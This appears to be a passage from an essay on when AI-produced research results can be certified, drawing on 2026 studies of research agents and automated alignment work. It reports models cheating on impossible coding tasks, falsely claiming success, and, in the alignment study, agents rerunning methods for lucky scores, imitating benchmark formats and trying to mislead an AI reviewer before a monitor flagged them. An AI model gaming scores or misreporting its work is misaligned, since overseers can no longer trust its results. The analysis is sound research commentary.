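A *scaling extrapolation* uses results from small models to predict how a larger one will perform. Suppose the error falls from 3 to 2.5 after a tenfold increase in computation, and to 2.25 after another. If k is the number of tenfold increases, the formulas 2 + (½)ᵏ and 1.5 + 3/(2 + k) both fit these three values exactly. After ten increases, the first predicts an error of 2.00 and the second 1.75. A checker can confirm that both formulas fit, but not which one will stay accurate for larger models. But the producer can publish a hash of the forecast before anyone trains the larger model, so that readers can later check whether it came true.

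A proof assistant can at most confirm that the conclusion of a conceptual argument follows from its premises. For example, someone might prove that every agent of a certain mathematical kind has reason to avoid being switched off. People who disagree about AI risk would accept the proof but still disagree about whether trained networks are agents of that kind.

### What research agents disclose now

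*Autonomous Research Agents* ranks the checks available to AI agents by two properties: whether passing the check means that the claim is true, and how hard it is to pass without being right. Its eight tiers, from strongest to weakest, are:

1. a formal verifier, as in theorem proving;
2. executable tests, as in programming;
3. a physical experiment or a simulator, as in automated laboratories;
4. cited sources, as in literature reviews;
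5. a stand-in score, as when an agent repeats experiments to raise a metric;
6. the judgement of human experts;
7. logs and messages between agents;
8. the model's own judgement.

Human experts rank below executable tests because an agent can mislead a person. Most of the research agents in the survey rely heavily on tiers 4 to 8, where no certificate in the strict sense exists.

The survey also recorded what the developers of 24 systems had released. Code was available for 83% of the systems and prompts for 71%, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run. The developers of about two thirds of the systems disclosed how they had selected their results.

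Nine of the systems use their results to decide what to do next. Seven of them base the decision on an internal score, and for an eighth the only evidence that it uses its results this way is its developers' claim. The ninth, CAMEO, a materials-science system that predates language-model agents, uses a physical measurement to choose the next experiment.

These rates are rough. A second person reclassified ten of the systems from their abstracts and agreed with 90% of the original entries for released files, but only 60% for selection and 50% for degree of autonomy. Nobody tested whether the released code runs. Still, requiring seeds and logs first seems sensible, since many developers already publish their code and could save these too with little extra work.

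### When a certificate is worth its cost

Suppose a result is wrong with probability p, a certificate would expose a share q of such errors, and an undetected error would waste L days of later work. A certificate then saves p·q·L days on average, and is worth requiring if it takes fewer days of work than that, including the time to produce it, check it, and compare the specification with the claim.

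For example, let p be 2% and q be 90%. If 40 later results depend on this one and each would take three days to repair, L is 120 and the average saving is about 2.2 days. If only one later result depends on it, the average saving is about 26 minutes, counting a day as eight hours. That would still justify a quick check of a construction, but not a week spent formalizing a proof.

L should include any harm outside research, such as the release of an unsafe model. It should leave out work that people would lose even with a certificate. For example, if a faulty kernel crashes on its first day of use, a certificate would have saved only that day's work.

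The chance of error depends on the producer and the task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Most tasks are possible, but an agent asked to prove an open conjecture may have been given an impossible one.

When a result first appears, the hardest quantity to estimate is how many later results will depend on it. A journal could therefore publish the result as provisional and require a certificate once other people start to build on it.

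### A chain of fifty results

Suppose a project consists of 50 results, each with an independent 2% probability of being wrong. The probability that all 50 are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. If 30 have certificates that never fail, only the other 20 can be wrong, and the probability rises to 0.98²⁰, or 67%.

The choice of which 30 results to certify also matters. Suppose each result uses the one before it, so that an error undermines everything after it. Without certificates, an average of 31 results are right and rest only on right results. Certifying the first 30 raises this average to 46, while certifying the last 30 raises it only to 36, because a certificate for a late result shows that it follows from earlier ones, but not that those are true.

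Real certificates can fail, usually because the specification does not match the claim. If they miss one error in ten, each certified result is still wrong with probability 0.2%, and all 50 results are right with probability 63%. If they miss half the errors, the probability that all 50 are right falls to 49%, and the certificates provide less than half the benefit of perfect ones.

Errors also have common causes, such as a wrong definition that every result uses. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a fault that makes all 50 results wrong, and other errors occur independently, so that each result's total risk is still 2%. Without certificates, the probability that all 50 are right is then 60%, compared with 36% if all errors were independent. The average number of wrong results per project is still one, but the errors are concentrated in fewer projects, including the one in a hundred where all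 50 results are wrong.

Common causes of error do more harm when results are supposed to confirm one another. Three independent studies that are each wrong 2% of the time will all be wrong about 8 times in a million. With the 1% common fault, all three are wrong at least once in a hundred. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be more serious for AI agents than for people, because agents often share weights, training methods and data. They warn that an overall safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every study behind it is right within its stated uncertainty, because the people combining the studies may overestimate how independent they are.

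Certificates can also share a fault. If the checker has a 1% chance of being useless, the probability that all 50 results are right falls only from 67% to 66%. But if someone later discovers the fault, all 30 certified results need rechecking at once, as happened with the 269 optimization bounds.

### Reproducible papers that experts rejected

Checking that results are reproducible would not have stopped two papers by AI agents that their expert reviewers considered clear failures. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving data unlike the data it was prepared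 for. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for GPUs to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce their results. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions more appealing. Yet the reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

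In the study of tables, the agent tested six measures it had designed. When these gave weak results, it argued that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a kind of "proof by example". The agent had based a universal claim on six examples. A certificate for each experiment would have been valid, but the conclusion would still have been unsupported.

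The agents also gave up on ideas too early. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five, and both finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent. An AI reviewer in the set-up found many of the faults that the human experts later found, and it never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which a very simple checker would have caught.

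A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had a similar outcome. The evidence is still limited because it covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of their team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which may have influenced the study. They plan to repeat it with newer models.

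### Alignment research with a score

Agents running the same model did much better when a score defined success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had them look for training methods that reduce ten known faults in small language models, such as deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests.

Each fault had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the agents' score was the share of the possible improvement they achieved:

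(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5. The agents had to maximize the geometric mean of these shares. If a method achieves shares of 0.8 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third, the ordinary average is 0.53 but the geometric mean is 0. An agent therefore could not succeed by neglecting one benchmark.

The agents never saw the test questions, and another benchmark for each fault was hidden from them entirely. Before each run, an agent had to describe its method in writing, and it could not change the description afterwards. A second AI model checked that the code matched the description. For all ten faults, the method with the best score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

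The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas of 28 human researchers on all seven faults the researchers worked on. But the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while each agent result was the best of about 150 attempts. For this reason, Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 cases, the agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the AI reviewer. None of the flagged methods was among those reported as best, though the monitor could have missed subtler cheating.

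The scores depend on specifications that have gaps. A method failed the test for lost abilities only if the top of the new model's margin of error was below the bottom of the old model's. With margins of 4 points on each side, a model could lose almost 8 points and still pass. The blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describes the judge as "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human". The paper refers more cautiously to benchmarks or evaluations fixed in advance, which is more accurate because language models grade some of them.

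In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on Petri, an automated audit of model behaviour, while the released model scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the model's Petri score, so this is weaker evidence than a result on a hidden test.

Given enough computing power, a succinct proof could certify any of these benchmark scores, but not that a model is honest in situations the benchmarks leave out. Chen and colleagues also point out that agents have nothing to optimize when a fault is too new or rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it.

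### Whether checking alignment research is easier than doing it

In 2022 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research. Jan Leike assumed the same in his plan to build an AI system that does alignment research and have people evaluate its work.

John Wentworth replied with the example of portable air conditioners. A single-hose model blows hot air out of the window, and warm air from outside leaks in to replace it. Buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine and leave good reviews, without noticing how much cooling they lose. Christiano thought Wentworth had exaggerated the loss, but the example still shows how checking can go wrong. Buyers could easily measure the temperature of the whole room, but they first have to know to measure it. In research, choosing the specification can likewise be the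 hard part.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that how well research can be evaluated depends on its kind. He distinguishes work that tries to improve a number, normal science that uses experiments or mathematics, and conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking about whether an argument is right. He is optimistic about evaluating the first two and considers much alignment research to be normal science. For conceptual research, he suggests using automated experiments to find out which ways of evaluating AI work can be trusted.

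Some evidence supports the optimistic view in cases where a number defines progress. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues including Leike, reports that agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one reader argued in reply to Carlsmith that progress in AI capabilities eventually shows up in objective measures such as revenue, while only fallible people can judge alignment. Developers can also recover from a failed attempt to make a model more capable, but perhaps not from releasing a dangerous one.

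Bowkis and colleagues make the related argument that an alignment mistake may come to light only after the model is in use, whereas science often corrects its mistakes through later experiments. Training agents on human approval also tends to leave the errors that people are worst at noticing. For instance, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer who has never seen a person make that mistake may not look for it.

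Even if these arguments are right, some results can be very easy to check. A person can check a factorization or a formal proof without being as clever as whoever produced it. The pessimists mainly worry about the last step, from such results to the conclusion that a new model is safe, and no known certificate covers that step.

### How far formal guarantees can reach

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers aim for that last step too. In their approach, called *guaranteed safe AI*, a developer supplies a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are safe, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the risk.

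Suppose a self-driving car must be able to stop within 41 metres. In a world model where the road's friction coefficient is always at least 0.5, a proof can show that 20 metres a second is a safe speed, because the stopping distance is at most 20²/(2 × 0.5 × 9.81), or 40.8 metres. On ice, with a coefficient of 0.1, the car would need 204 metres, so it would crash even though the proof is still valid.

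Andrew Dickson objected later in 2024 that this problem affects every formal guarantee about the physical world. A proof is about symbols, and nobody has an accurate enough model of a human body or a society, or could measure the present state of either in enough detail to use such a model. He did not expect AI to remove these obstacles soon.

Supporters reply that the world model does not have to be exact. It can include uncertainty and make cautious assumptions, and the system can switch to a safe fallback when its observations no longer fit the model. In the example, a model that allows for ice would limit the car to just under 9 metres a second. This makes the guarantee much more reliable, but the car is less useful on a dry road.

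This reply works best for narrow systems whose surroundings engineers understand well. It is less useful for a claim such as "this assistant will not manipulate its users", because a cautious model of human psychology would have to include almost any reaction. Guarantees about software avoid most of this difficulty, since a program's behaviour follows from definitions that people wrote down. A certificate can therefore cover the whole claim for a sorting program, but only part of it for an AI assistant.

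### Whether a requirement would steer research

If journals accepted only certified results, researchers would have a reason to choose questions whose answers can be certified. This could be especially harmful in AI safety. Bowkis and colleagues note that progress in capabilities is usually easy to measure, while alignment research has to rely on indirect evidence and judgement. Requiring certificates for all results would therefore favour work that makes models more capable over work on whether they are safe.

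The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues show what this could look like. When criticised, they retreated to smaller claims that were easier to defend. David Africa, one of the reviewers, observed that the agents' hypotheses became less interesting as well as narrower.

A requirement can also lead to better certificates. For example, after SAT competitions began to require proofs, researchers found a practical way to log parity reasoning with VeriPB. But SAT solvers already had an exact specification, which a conceptual argument lacks.

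Journals could avoid the worst effects of requiring certificates by also accepting uncertified results if they carry a label. In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) propose suitable labels for AI-assisted work in information theory, which is the mathematics of communication and data compression. The labels give separate ratings for the reasoning and any computation.

| Level | Reasoning (A) | Computation (N) |
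|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has checked all the essential reasoning | The proof does not depend on a computation |
| 1 | The authors or their collaborators checked it | Ordinary numerical evidence |
| 2 | An independent expert checked it | A rigorous certificate, such as one in exact arithmetic |
| 3 | A proof assistant checked it | Someone reproduced the certificate independently, or formally verified both its checker and its link to the theorem |

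A reader can trust a result only as far as its weakest essential part. If a theorem rests on a certified computation (N-2) but nobody has checked the argument that connects the two (A-0), the theorem is provisional. Heule's proof about Schur's problem has a verified checker, but that alone does not bring it to N-3 under these definitions, because he did not verify the program that turned the problem into clauses. Tian and Narayanan would not publish every labeled result. They want a theorem to reach at least A-1, except in unusual cases.

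Eigner and colleagues apply the same idea to wording. An author may write "proved" only for a general proof or an exact certificate, and must otherwise use a phrase such as "checked on examples" or "numerically supported".

Labels only partly answer the objection. Even if journals accept uncertified results, researchers will prefer questions that produce certified ones if employers and funders reward them. Authors may also certify a trivial part of a paper and advertise the whole paper as certified. Rating each claim by its weakest essential part would prevent this, but someone has to decide which parts are essential. Journals that accept uncertified claims also still have to ration their reviewers' time, because agents can produce such claims in almost unlimited numbers.

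A journal could therefore set its requirements by type of result. It would demand a certificate for a construction, and for a theorem if the decision rule justifies the effort. Experimental papers would include committed files, logs and a plan made in advance. Conceptual papers would go to human reviewers and compete only with one another for a reserved share of the journal's space. Reviewers would have more time for these papers because they would no longer have to check long proofs line by line.
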